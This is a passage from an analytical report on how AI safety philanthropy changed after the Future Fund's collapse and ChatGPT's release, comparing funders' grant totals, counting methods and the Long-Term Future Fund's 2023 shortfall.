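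Tallinn's own giving rose by $21 million across all the funds it went through, and starting from that figure avoids counting his money twice. Adding D and Foresight brings the new private money to about $24 million. This total leaves out the Future of Life Institute and Zhang's fund, whose 2023 contributions are unknown, but it includes some of Tallinn's grants to causes other than AI. It is about a third of the roughly $75 million that the Future Fund might have given to AI safety in a full year.

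Adding the two company programmes and one year of the National Science Foundation's funding, excluding Open Philanthropy's share, would bring the total to about $51 million. Only the British taskforce could have closed the rest of the gap, but most of the Future Fund's former grantees could not apply to it for a grant.

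## Did AI safety funding rise or fall after 2022?

By the most consistent count available, the main philanthropic funders gave about 31% less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022, mostly because the Future Fund closed. The remaining funders gave about 6% less, a drop small enough that a different counting method can show a rise. Funding then grew and was several times larger by 2026, though the figures for those years cover more funders and more kinds of work.

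The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Stephen McAleese, who searched the main funders' grant databases for work on reducing the risks from advanced AI. He left out research on other problems with AI, such as privacy and disinformation. For 2025 and 2026, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each large funder gives, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that organisation's own totals. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

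| Funder | What the figure covers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI safety, McAleese's count | — | 73 | 46 | 63.6 | — | — |
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, its own count | — | — | — | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI safety, McAleese's count | — | 7 | 30 | 13.2 | — | — |
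| Survival and Flourishing Fund | All causes | — | 18 | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Jaan Tallinn | All causes, including gifts through the row above | 22 | 23 | 44 | 51 | — | — |
| Long-Term Future Fund | AI safety, McAleese's count | — | 5 | 4.3 | 4 | — | — |
| Future Fund | AI safety, February to August 2022 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows overlap, so adding up a column would count some money twice. Coverage of 2021 is especially thin. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. A count of grantmaking funds would miss both gifts, which together came to nearly as much as Tallinn gave to all causes.

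McAleese's count is better for comparing 2022 with 2023 than Manifund's Trace database because it uses one definition of AI safety for both years, though it covers fewer funders. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants since 2003 and draws on an archived copy of the Future Fund's website. But AI assigns most of its cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. The database also contains guesses for funders that don't publish their grants. For JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

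### The fall from 2022 to 2023

In McAleese's count, the four main funders gave $117 million in 2022, including $32 million from the Future Fund. The other three gave $85 million that year and about $80 million in 2023, so the loss of the Future Fund accounts for about seven-eighths of the fall in the total.

The surviving funders' total changed little only because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants rose by $23 million, nearly offsetting a $27 million fall in Open Philanthropy's.

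McAleese had predicted much the same result in July 2023, projecting that the major funders would give about 30% less than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona doubted that the fall would be so large, because his projection included only $50 million from Open Philanthropy. They counted about $36 million in its public grants from January to July. They extended that pace to December, allowed for some late reporting, and estimated about $60 million for the year. With their figure, the projected fall would have been a little over 20%. They still thought the major funders would probably spend less than in 2022.

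McAleese later put Open Philanthropy's 2023 total at $46 million, closer to his own forecast than to Skoglund and Jona's. If both counts cover the same grants, Open Philanthropy made only about $10 million of AI safety grants in the last five months of the year. That is possible, because a few large grants can make up most of the total for a short period. In April 2023, for example, it gave $6.9 million to Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, together about 30% of everything Skoglund and Jona had counted by July.

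But $46 million may be too low. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants had not grown much in 2023, whereas McAleese's figures show its AI safety grants falling by 37%. Both could be right if grants for biosecurity and community building rose. Alternatively, the public database may have been missing some AI grants. If the true figure was $60 million, the surviving funders gave 11% more in 2023 than in 2022.

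Even a steady total could leave researchers short of money, because the number of people seeking it was growing. Skoglund and Jona cite very rough estimates of 20 full-time technical AI safety researchers at the end of 2016 and 300 in September 2022, which implies growth of about 60% a year. In the summer of 2023, about 600 applicants asked Lightspeed Grants for a total of $150 million, but it had $5 million to give. Many of those projects may not have deserved money, so the gap doesn't measure a shortage of funding.

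In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote, mostly from word of mouth, that grantmakers had long lacked good projects but had begun to lack money "within the past month or two". If his timing is right, the shortage began about six months after the Future Fund closed, which suggests that rising demand contributed to it, in addition to the loss of the fund's money.

### How the counting rules change the answer

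A funder may announce, approve and pay a grant in different years. OpenAI announced its $10 million programme in December 2023, but McAleese counts the money in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum announced its $10 million in October 2023, but Manifund reports that most of it was paid out in 2024 and 2025. Counting by announcement date would put all $20 million in 2023 and make that year look much better than it felt to researchers. Some announced money is never paid. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once planned to give AI safety $20 million a year, but it seems not to have carried out the plan.

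Approvals and payments also differ slightly in ordinary grantmaking. The Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13 million in grants from January 2022 to April 2023 and paid $12.16 million (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Whether to date a grant by its approval or its payment depends on the question. A researcher's salary depends on the payment, but the approval is better evidence of what the funder was thinking at the time.

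Multi-year grants raise a similar problem. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Counting by grant date puts all of it in 2021, while spreading it evenly puts $2.2 million in each year to 2025. Spreading all of Open Philanthropy's grants this way would probably shrink the 2023 fall in its funding, since earlier grants would still be paying for work. It would make little difference to the Future Fund's figures, because the bankruptcy stopped any later instalments.

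Some grants never appear in public records, and others appear late. The Long-Term Future Fund's report for 2022 and early 2023 leaves out 52 grantees who asked not to be listed publicly and received a total of $1.41 million. Late entries matter more, because they make funding in the latest year look lower than it was. Commenters on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* (2023) noticed that a sister fund for global health had corrected its 2022 total from $4.8 million to $11 million about a year late.

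The gaps in Coefficient Giving's records are much larger. As of 1 November 2026, its public database listed $240.6 million in grants for the year from its main AI fund. The database lacked three more grants that Manifund knew of, together worth at least $240 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes one of these, $160 million to the research organisation Resolution, as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. Totals for past years can also fall. The 2025 figure for another of its funds dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in September 2026, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

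Regranting can make the same dollar appear twice. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made $6.67 million of grants across all its causes. Adding the two gives $9.77 million, but only $6.67 million reached projects. If Gᵢ is everything that funder i gives, and Rᵢⱼ is the part it gives to another funder j in the list, the amount that reaches projects is

T = Σ Gᵢ − Σ Rᵢⱼ.

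McAleese makes this correction by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund. The formula assumes that the second funder passes the money on in the same year, which it may not.

Lightspeed Grants creates another overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two rounds in 2023 came to about $42 million with Lightspeed's $9.6 million and about $33 million without it. The fund's own chart shows $33 million, so it apparently leaves Lightspeed out, while McAleese includes it.

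The definition of AI safety can matter even more than these rules. For 2022, McAleese counts about $7 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants as AI safety, while Skoglund and Jona report about $18 million in grants across all causes. Comparing the $7 million with the fund's 2023 total of $33 million for all causes would make its giving appear to have almost quintupled, when the all-cause totals rose by about 80%.

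McAleese's figures imply that AI safety's share of this money rose from about 39% in 2022 to 71% in 2023, counting Lightspeed. Tallinn and his advisers may have turned towards AI that quickly, but McAleese may also have used a looser definition of AI safety for the 2023 grants. If the share had been 71% in both years, the surviving funders' total would have fallen by about 12% rather than 6%.

Definitions of AI safety funding also differ on whether they include governance and fieldbuilding (finding and training people for AI safety). *A genealogy of AI safety* puts governance funding at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, and describes it as having "exploded after ChatGPT". Those two figures cannot show whether the growth came before or after ChatGPT, which was released more than four years after the start of 2018. For 2024, Coefficient Giving's total for technical safety, security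 and fieldbuilding is 2.6 times McAleese's total for its AI safety grants.

McAleese also estimated what four companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture) spent on their own safety research. He multiplied the likely number of researchers by their salaries, then roughly doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding small donors, universities and the National Science Foundation's new programme brings the total from these other sources to about $45 million in 2023. Without the new programme, the 2022 total would have been about $35 million.

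| How to count | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders, with the Future Fund at $32 million | $117 million | $80 million | −31% |
| Main funders, with the Future Fund at its June figure of $20 million | $105 million | $80 million | −24% |
| Main funders, without the Future Fund | $85 million | $80 million | −6% |
| Without the Future Fund, and with Open Philanthropy at $60 million in 2023 | $85 million | $94 million | +11% |
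| Without the Future Fund, but with companies and other sources | $120 million | $125 million | +4% |

The last row uses the same $32 million for the companies in both years, so it cannot show whether their safety teams grew. It also counts some Open Philanthropy money twice, because Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation's programme.

For 2024, McAleese found about $111 million from all the sources he listed. The three surviving funders gave $81 million of it, almost the same as their $80 million in 2023. The other $30 million came from sources outside the 2023 figure, so the 38% difference between the two totals partly reflects wider coverage. Some of the $30 million was real growth, including nearly $13 million from the OpenAI and Frontier Model Forum programmes, which had paid out little or nothing in 2023.

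The 2024 figure may also be too low. McAleese counted $19.86 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund across all causes, less than half the $41 million on the fund's own chart. Tallinn's report that he gave $51 million that year fits the larger number better. If two-thirds of the $41 million went to AI safety, as in McAleese's count, the surviving funders gave about 18% more in 2024 than in 2023.

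### A decline that disappeared

*Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025) shows how easily missing sources can produce a false trend. Jacco Rubens combined grants from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. He adjusted for inflation and removed Open Philanthropy grants that also appeared in GiveWell's or EA Funds' records. An earlier analyst had instead removed every GiveWell grant that listed Open Philanthropy as a donor. Rubens thought this removed too much, because many of those grants also had other donors.

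Rubens's first conclusion was that grants from effective altruist funders had been on a "steady downward trend" since 2022. His figures covered global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Because the 2025 data were incomplete, he estimated the rest of that year from the months that seemed complete. For GiveWell, he doubled the total for the first half.

Readers soon found large gaps in the data. Open Philanthropy's database might have been missing up to half of its 2025 catastrophic-risk spending, and GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than Rubens had estimated. Another comparison, by Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers, had included more funders and found that total funding rose from 2023 to 2024. Rubens added the new figures and withdrew his conclusion.

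The corrected data don't establish a steady rise either. Rubens added sources for 2024 and 2025 without adding the same ones for earlier years, and warned that the periods were no longer comparable. A commenter calculated from his original data that funding for longtermist work and existential risks fell by 13% from 2022 to 2024. Those data didn't include the Future Fund, so they agree fairly well with McAleese's finding that the surviving funders gave slightly less in 2024 than in 2022. Rubens's inflation adjustment would make any fall look larger.

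One reader suggested adding up what charities receive instead of what funders give. That would include donors nobody had thought to list and avoid most double counting, but someone who had considered the idea found it much harder to get the data from charities. Databases that automatically collect published grants save work but have the same weakness as their sources. When Foerster (2026) launched the *EA Grants Database*, a reader noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages did. Foerster fixed the technical fault the same day, but until then users could have concluded that the funder had stopped giving.

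### Was the response to ChatGPT merely late?

ChatGPT may have persuaded funders to give much more, but the money may have taken two or three years to arrive. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year and had committed $352 million in August.

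Manifund's estimates show similar growth across the field:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | — | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
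| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

These totals are not directly comparable with McAleese's $80 million for 2023, because they are estimates with a much wider scope and some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving's $409 million is the sum of two funds' published grants, and one of those funds also supports work on other catastrophic risks. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, which include animal welfare.

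The forecasts for 2026 are also uncertain. One estimate from earlier in the year, $350 million for Longview's total, came from doubling its growth up to June. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Across all its programmes, it had reportedly approved over $750 million in grants by late September but paid out less than $200 million.

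Still, changes in counting cannot explain all the growth. Coefficient Giving's own totals, which cover the same kinds of work, rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2026.

Open Philanthropy's plans suggest that ChatGPT directly explains only part of this growth. In March 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy set a goal of roughly doubling its catastrophic-risk spending, and its AI commitments alone had doubled by 2025. It had already had time to consider ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the political response to them when it set that goal, so the later growth, which went well beyond the goal, probably had other causes. The comparison is imperfect because the goal also covered biosecurity, and a commitment made in 2026 may pay for several years of work.

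A shortage of grantmakers could have delayed the part of the growth that Open Philanthropy had planned. It had about 15 people on its AI teams in the autumn of 2023, and Manifund now counts 43. But the shortage began before ChatGPT, so some of the growth that followed new hiring would have happened without ChatGPT. If funding had grown from $168 million in 2024 at 50% a year, Berger's estimate of the growth in good opportunities, it would have reached $378 million by 2026, less than half of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit.

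Coefficient Giving also had more money. Its main donors' assets had partly recovered by 2024, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025. Money from other donors more than doubled, to over $200 million. AI commitments grew by 109%, about twice the rate of total giving, so Coefficient Giving must also have given AI a larger share.

Later models are a likelier reason for that shift than ChatGPT. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that it had spent the past year and a half changing how it worked because transformative AI might arrive soon. The change therefore began in early 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Berger acknowledged that year that better models had also made technical safety research more valuable. ChatGPT may have contributed to those models by drawing investment into the industry, but this would be a different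 effect from alarming donors in 2023.

The AI boom also created new fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give on this scale because ChatGPT helped make its stake in OpenAI valuable. ChatGPT may therefore have increased AI safety funding by making a funder richer, whether or not it made anyone more worried about AI.

Long-standing donors account for much of the remaining growth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round grew from $34 million in 2025 to $63 million in 2026, of which $34 million came from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz.

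According to the forum post that introduced the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Newly converted donors had not yet contributed much money. The bulletin's November edition includes two possible exceptions. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies, though some of its donors may have supported AI safety before. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, co-founded a foundation in 2023 that began funding AI safety groups, and in September 2026 he committed €50 million over three to seven years. He may be the kind of late donor that this explanation predicts, but his commitment is at most about €17 million a year.

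## Which projects gained and lost funding in 2023?

People early in their careers who wanted small grants for independent research lost the most funding in 2023, mainly because the funds that served them ran short of money. Funders showed the clearest new interest in policy work and evaluations of AI models, probably in large part because of the new models. For much of the other work, either cause would have led to about the same funding.

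The evidence is uneven. The Long-Term Future Fund explained its decisions in detail, including its threshold for funding, but it gave only about $4 million to AI safety in 2023. Larger funders announced what they wanted to support but said little about what they rejected.

### The shortage of mid-2023

Wentworth (2023) reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had run short of money. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants had far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his own research, could not afford every grant it wanted to make. He concluded that grants for recruiting and training newcomers now made much less sense to grantmakers.

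Most readers who replied agreed that money was short, but some thought the shortage had started earlier, and one dated it to the FTX collapse. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, published that August, shows that the news had spread slowly. Its author had spent about six months asking people whether to do alignment research or to earn money and donate it, and nobody had described a serious shortage. Wentworth's "past month or two" may therefore be when grantmakers started talking about the problem, some time after it began.

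According to Bergal and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023 and had $992,870 left on 3 July. It then put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed its bar. A fund with savings can keep making grants for months after its income falls, so a shortage that appeared in June could still have started with FTX's collapse in November 2022.

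The number of applications is harder to interpret. Lightspeed's roughly 600 applicants asked for $150 million and could have used as much as $350 million. One commenter on Wentworth's post estimated that only $2–3 million of this was for high-quality work, which Lightspeed could have covered with its original $5 million. But the commenter's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, which allows for anything from a large surplus to a severe shortage.

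The Nonlinear Network received about 500 applications in its first round, most of them from people who had not applied to similar funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund. Somebody who had just lost a Future Fund grant would probably have tried the established funders too, so many of Nonlinear's applicants were probably new to the field, or at least new to asking for money.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's missing $450,000 a month

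The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported making about 250 grants worth about $10 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied much of that money, also employed the fund's chair, Asya Bergal. In August 2023 the two organisations announced that they would separate. Bergal would step down as chair. Open Philanthropy would stop giving the fund fixed grants and instead, for six months, add $2 to every $1 other donors gave, up to $3.5 million.

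The new arrangement gave other donors more influence. Under the old one, Open Philanthropy might have given a dollar less for each extra dollar the public gave, as *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) points out. FTX's collapse had made both organisations keener on a second funder that was visibly independent, and Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect its reputation. Neither organisation mentioned ChatGPT as a reason.

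The fund wanted to spend $1 million a month, which was how much it thought it could usefully give under the higher bar for grants it had adopted in November 2022. It expected about $120,000 a month from ordinary donors, or $360,000 with Open Philanthropy's contribution, which left a monthly gap of $640,000. It appealed for donations and had raised about $1.1 million by 13 September. With matching, that came to $3.3 million, or $550,000 a month for six months.

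The often-quoted gap of $450,000 a month is how far the fund remained from its own target after this appeal, not a fall in its income. Linch wrote that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" for those six months, though it could still make good use of more money. Donors had used up the match by late December. The matching arrangement was meant to make the fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy paid two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than it had supplied in 2022.

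Linch and calebp thought donations had been low mainly because of FTX, whose collapse left other organisations asking the same donors for help, and partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly. A commenter suggested that the fund might also be short of money because it no longer met Open Philanthropy's higher bar, which would make the matching offer a kind of parting grant, but Open Philanthropy did not say this. If the commenter was right, the fund still lost money because of FTX, but less directly.

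### More applicants or less money?

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Over the next 11 months it accepted 19.3%, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*. It is tempting to take this as a measure of the shortage, but a fund's acceptance rate can halve for different reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that every applicant asks for $10,000:

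| | Applications | Budget | Grants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | $400,000 | 40 | 40% |
| The budget halves | 100 | $200,000 | 20 | 20% |
| Applications double | 200 | $400,000 | 40 | 20% |
| Some of each | 150 | $300,000 | 30 | 20% |

If the budget halves, 20 projects that would have received money get none. The fund supports as many projects as before if applications double, and no good project loses funding if all the new applications are weak.

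The acceptance rate means little on its own. In 2020, before the Future Fund or ChatGPT existed, the fund approved 34 of 211 applications, or 16%. The Future Fund accepted only 4% of the applications to its open call, even though it had more money than it could easily spend.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid about 20 grants a month from January 2022 to April 2023 and about 13 a month after that, while the average grant stayed at around $37,000 or $38,000. Applications held steady, at roughly 74 a month in the earlier period and 75 in the later one, which suggests that the acceptance rate fell almost entirely because the fund made fewer grants. These counts are rough. The published acceptance rate of 37.4% is too high for the earlier period's grants and applications, so it must leave out some applications, and the later count may leave out others.

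Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund grew most before ChatGPT's release. The fund received 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, then about 75. Any increase due to ChatGPT was therefore smaller than the previous year's growth and soon faded. Some of the early 2023 applicants also came because of FTX's collapse. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) says the collapse both increased applications and made each decision harder, since rejected applicants had fewer other places to go.

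Estimating what it would have cost the Long-Term Future Fund to keep its old standard is a better way to separate demand from supply. The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves those whose average score passes a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August. That month, the fund calculated that it would need $7.5 million over six months to fund everything above 2.0. It had previously been spending $5–6 million every six months, so the cost of the old standard had risen by roughly 25–50%. The fund had only about $1 million for the next six months before the appeal and $3.3 million after it.

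So the fund had more good applications and less money, and the lack of money was the bigger problem. This assumes that a score of 2.0 meant the same in 2023 as in 2022, which is doubtful because the fund's managers changed so often.

The increase in good applications is hard to attribute to any one event. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a former Amazon employee described moving towards AI safety after layoffs there, and said that GPT-4's release had also made the work seem more urgent. Someone who had left Waymo after a hiring freeze and layoffs told a similar story. Another commenter attributed the increase to the Future Fund itself, saying that its money, and the promise of more, had encouraged people to start projects that needed other funders after it collapsed.

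### Who fell below the bar?

The Long-Term Future Fund described one type of applicant who was always close to its threshold. These applicants were students or recent graduates of leading universities who wanted six months or a year to do independent research. They showed some ability and commitment but had no very convincing proposal. Linch thought the typical application of this kind would have just passed the threshold used before November 2022 but just missed the higher one that replaced it.

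These applicants lost their chance because the fund had raised its bar, a decision it explained by the fall in longtermist funding. Zhang and colleagues attribute the further increases in 2023 to the fund's own lack of cash, and say that the bar peaked around September and returned to roughly its early-2023 level once donations arrived.

To show donors what their money would buy, the fund also published invented examples based on real applications. It ranked six months of applications by score, picked some at random at each level, and altered and combined them to hide the applicants' identities. The table lists a few of the projects the fund could add as its six-month budget grew.

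| Budget for six months | Examples of what the fund could add |
|---|---|
| $1 million | A new approach to interpretability using language models ($120,000); advice to an American think tank on existential risk ($50,000) |
| $5 million | Research on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000); a paper on competition law and AI safety ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | A move into agent foundations by someone whose earlier training grant had produced little ($85,000) |
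| $10 million | Travel for a doctoral student to present an alignment paper ($2,000) |

Interpretability research tries to work out how AI models work internally. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how any goal-directed system reasons and acts. The agent foundations project ranks below the interpretability one here, but its applicant also had a weak record, and a handful of examples is too few to show which subjects the fund preferred. The evaluations project is more informative because the threshold in August 2023 lay between the $1 million and $5 million levels, so a project like it could easily have missed out even though other funders were starting to favour its subject.

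Small applicants had few alternatives. A commenter on Wentworth's post calculated that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000, compared with $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. Assessing a stranger's request for $19,000 can take as long as assessing a well-known organisation's request for a million, and Open Philanthropy's staff already had too little time. New money did not necessarily reach small applicants either. Another commenter had heard that wealthy people were approaching professors who worked on AI safety, but that the professors had no good way to spend the money.

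### What each cause predicts

The Future Fund's closure should have hurt its own grantees, along with small and speculative projects that depended on regrantors or on funds with little money to spare. ChatGPT and GPT-4 should have helped work on language models, tests of what such models can do, and policy. Some projects belong to both groups:

| Project | Expected effect of losing the Future Fund | Expected effect of the new models |
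|---|---|---|
| Small or unproven, on language models, evaluations or policy | Less money | More money |
| Small or unproven, on other subjects | Less money | No gain, perhaps a loss |
| Established, on language models, evaluations or policy | Little change, unless FTX had funded it | More money |
| Established, on other subjects | Little change, unless FTX had funded it | No gain, perhaps a loss |

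The funding shortage after FTX's collapse and the release of ChatGPT could each explain why an unknown theorist lost a grant in 2023, so such a case is poor evidence for either. A small project on language models is a better test, because the shortage would have made funding less likely and ChatGPT would have made it more likely. The evaluations example suggests that the shortage mattered more for such projects at the Long-Term Future Fund.

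Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, half of her salary for two years, to continue a highly mathematical research programme. It had given her a similar amount in late 2020. One would expect funders to keep supporting an established researcher like her if they were short of money but still interested in theory. However, she is only one person, and Bergal and colleagues do not say whether the fund decided on the grant before or after November 2022.

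Research progress also changed which projects looked worth funding, and interpretability is the best example. Zhang and colleagues write that the fund became mildly to moderately stricter with applications in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal parts in detail. The work had gone well enough that other funders and employers wanted to support it, so the fund's money could do more elsewhere.

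Some of the fund's grantees had contributed to that success. Logan Smith, who had received $40,000 every six months for two years, worked with Hoagy Cunningham and others on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into pieces that are easier to interpret. Anthropic published similar work at around the same time, and Linch believed it had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable. Either way, an interpretability applicant rejected in early 2024 may have been turned down because the subject had become so popular, and it would be a mistake to count that rejection as a loss from FTX.

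For evaluations, the effect of maturing research is harder to separate from the effect of new models. Skoglund and Jona suggest that funders had become clearer about what to support, and give evaluations as an example. People had been unsure which governance work would reliably do good, and many now agreed that testing models would. But models are more worth testing when they are capable enough to be dangerous, and a government that has just become aware of chatbots is more likely to want the results. So the new models may be part of why evaluations seemed ready for support.

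Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls for proposals, on benchmarks for language-model agents and on the effects of language models, are the most direct link between capability releases and funding for particular kinds of work. But according to Berger, both calls were still open in March 2024, so a count of 2023 grants would miss much of the money they led to.

Funders had separate reasons to support policy work. Skoglund and Jona mention the European Union's AI Act, Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI in the United States and the British summit as decisions that well-timed grants might influence. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so some of this opportunity existed before ChatGPT, but the forum and the summit came after ChatGPT's release. Tallinn's revised priorities of July 2023 also seem to have favoured governance. The Future Fund's collapse gave funders no obvious reason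 to prefer policy to technical research.

The turn to policy and evaluations is therefore better evidence for the effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4 than the general funding shortage is. But it is mostly evidence of what funders wanted, because a priority list or an open call does not show how much money moved or which other work would have received it.

### The Center for AI Safety, Alexander Turner and SERI MATS

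The Center for AI Safety received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022 and $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023. But in July, less than two months after the center's statement on extinction risk made news around the world, a commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that the organisation was short of money.

Open Philanthropy's grant came five months after FTX failed and about a month after GPT-4's release, so its date fits either explanation. The grant may have replaced FTX's support, or the organisation's work may have looked more valuable now that politicians were paying attention. The complaint in July fits the loss of FTX better, because the new grant was smaller than what FTX had paid the year before and the organisation might have to return some of FTX's money.

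Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, won much larger grants in 2023 than in earlier years. The Long-Term Future Fund had given him $30,000 in both 2020 and 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, partly for mathematical work on why AI systems might seek power. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved another $220,000 for him, though it had not yet paid the $220,000 when Bergal and colleagues wrote their report. The team worked on steering vectors, which change a language model's behavior by altering its internal activity while it runs.

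Habryka, who assessed the grants, said that his reasons had been much the same throughout, although the pattern looks like money following language models. He disagreed with many of Turner's choices of subject but still considered these some of the fund's best recent grants, because Turner's work was good and had partly changed Habryka's mind. The research did not need ChatGPT, since one of the models that the team steered, GPT-2 XL, dated from 2019. The amounts are also not directly comparable, because $220,000 was a full salary for a year, while the 2022 grant only topped up a fellowship. A fund that is short of money may prefer people it already trusts, and this explanation fits Turner's case at least as well as a change of subject does.

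SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, received $316,000 from the fund in June 2022 for an eight-week programme. It survived FTX's collapse and grew, so the shortage did not affect all training. But in August 2023, Linch and calebp quoted Habryka as saying that many of its participants had applied to the fund to continue their research. The 2022 grant had helped to train some of these applicants. Habryka thought their applications were better than usual and could not wait, but the fund lacked the money to approve them.

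## Can the effects of FTX and ChatGPT be separated?

The effects can be separated for a few decisions. Open Philanthropy's first reactions in November 2022 came before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused them, and some later government programmes have no plausible connection with FTX. For most private grants in 2023, neither cause can be ruled out. Researchers could compare AI safety with another cause area, compare grantees with each other, or look at what happened after later models came out. Each method needs an assumption that is doubtful in a field with so few funders.

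### What the dates rule out

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it cannot have caused any decision made before then. This is the most reliable test available because it assumes only that causes come before effects and that the date of the decision is known.

| Decision | When | Could ChatGPT or GPT-4 have caused it? | Could FTX's collapse have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's pause and its intention to raise the bar | 10 November 2022 | No | Yes, and Karnofsky said so |
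| Open Philanthropy's review of the split between causes | Autumn 2022 | Only if the decision came at the very end of the year | Only if it came in November or later |
| The level of the new bar | December 2022 to January 2023 | Possibly | Yes |
| Karnofsky's handover to Berger | March 2023, after more than a year's preparation | It may have affected the timing | Unlikely |
| The British government's taskforce | April 2023 | Yes | No plausible link |
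| The cut to GiveWell's charities | GiveWell expected it by April 2023 | Possibly | Possibly |
| The Long-Term Future Fund's separation from Open Philanthropy | August 2023 | Neither organisation mentioned it | Yes, in part |
| Open Philanthropy's hiring round | September 2023 | Yes, in part | Yes, in part |
| Open Philanthropy's calls for research on language models | 2023 | Yes | No plausible link |
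| Tallinn's larger donations | During 2023 | Possibly | Possibly |

The test favours FTX as an explanation because FTX failed 19 days before ChatGPT was released. A decision's date can rule out ChatGPT as a cause if it falls within those 19 days, but no date after 11 November can rule out FTX. An analyst can only do that by arguing from the purpose of the money, as with the British taskforce, which is less certain than comparing dates.

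Even a clear date may apply to only part of a decision. Open Philanthropy, for example, chose the level of its funding bar after ChatGPT's release. Funders who had seen an unreleased model might also have reacted to it before the public could, which would be an effect of AI progress but not of ChatGPT's launch.

The table also doesn't show how much money each cause moved. More of its decisions have a link to FTX than don't, but counting decisions gives Tallinn's $21 million increase the same weight as the call for Future Fund grantees, which led to perhaps a few million dollars of grants.

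### Biosecurity as a comparison

Biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, also lost the Future Fund's money but had no event like ChatGPT. If AI safety funding did better than biosecurity funding after November 2022, ChatGPT might explain the difference.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Let A₀ and A₁ be AI safety funding before and after November 2022, and let B₀ and B₁ be the same for biosecurity. The estimate is

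D = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

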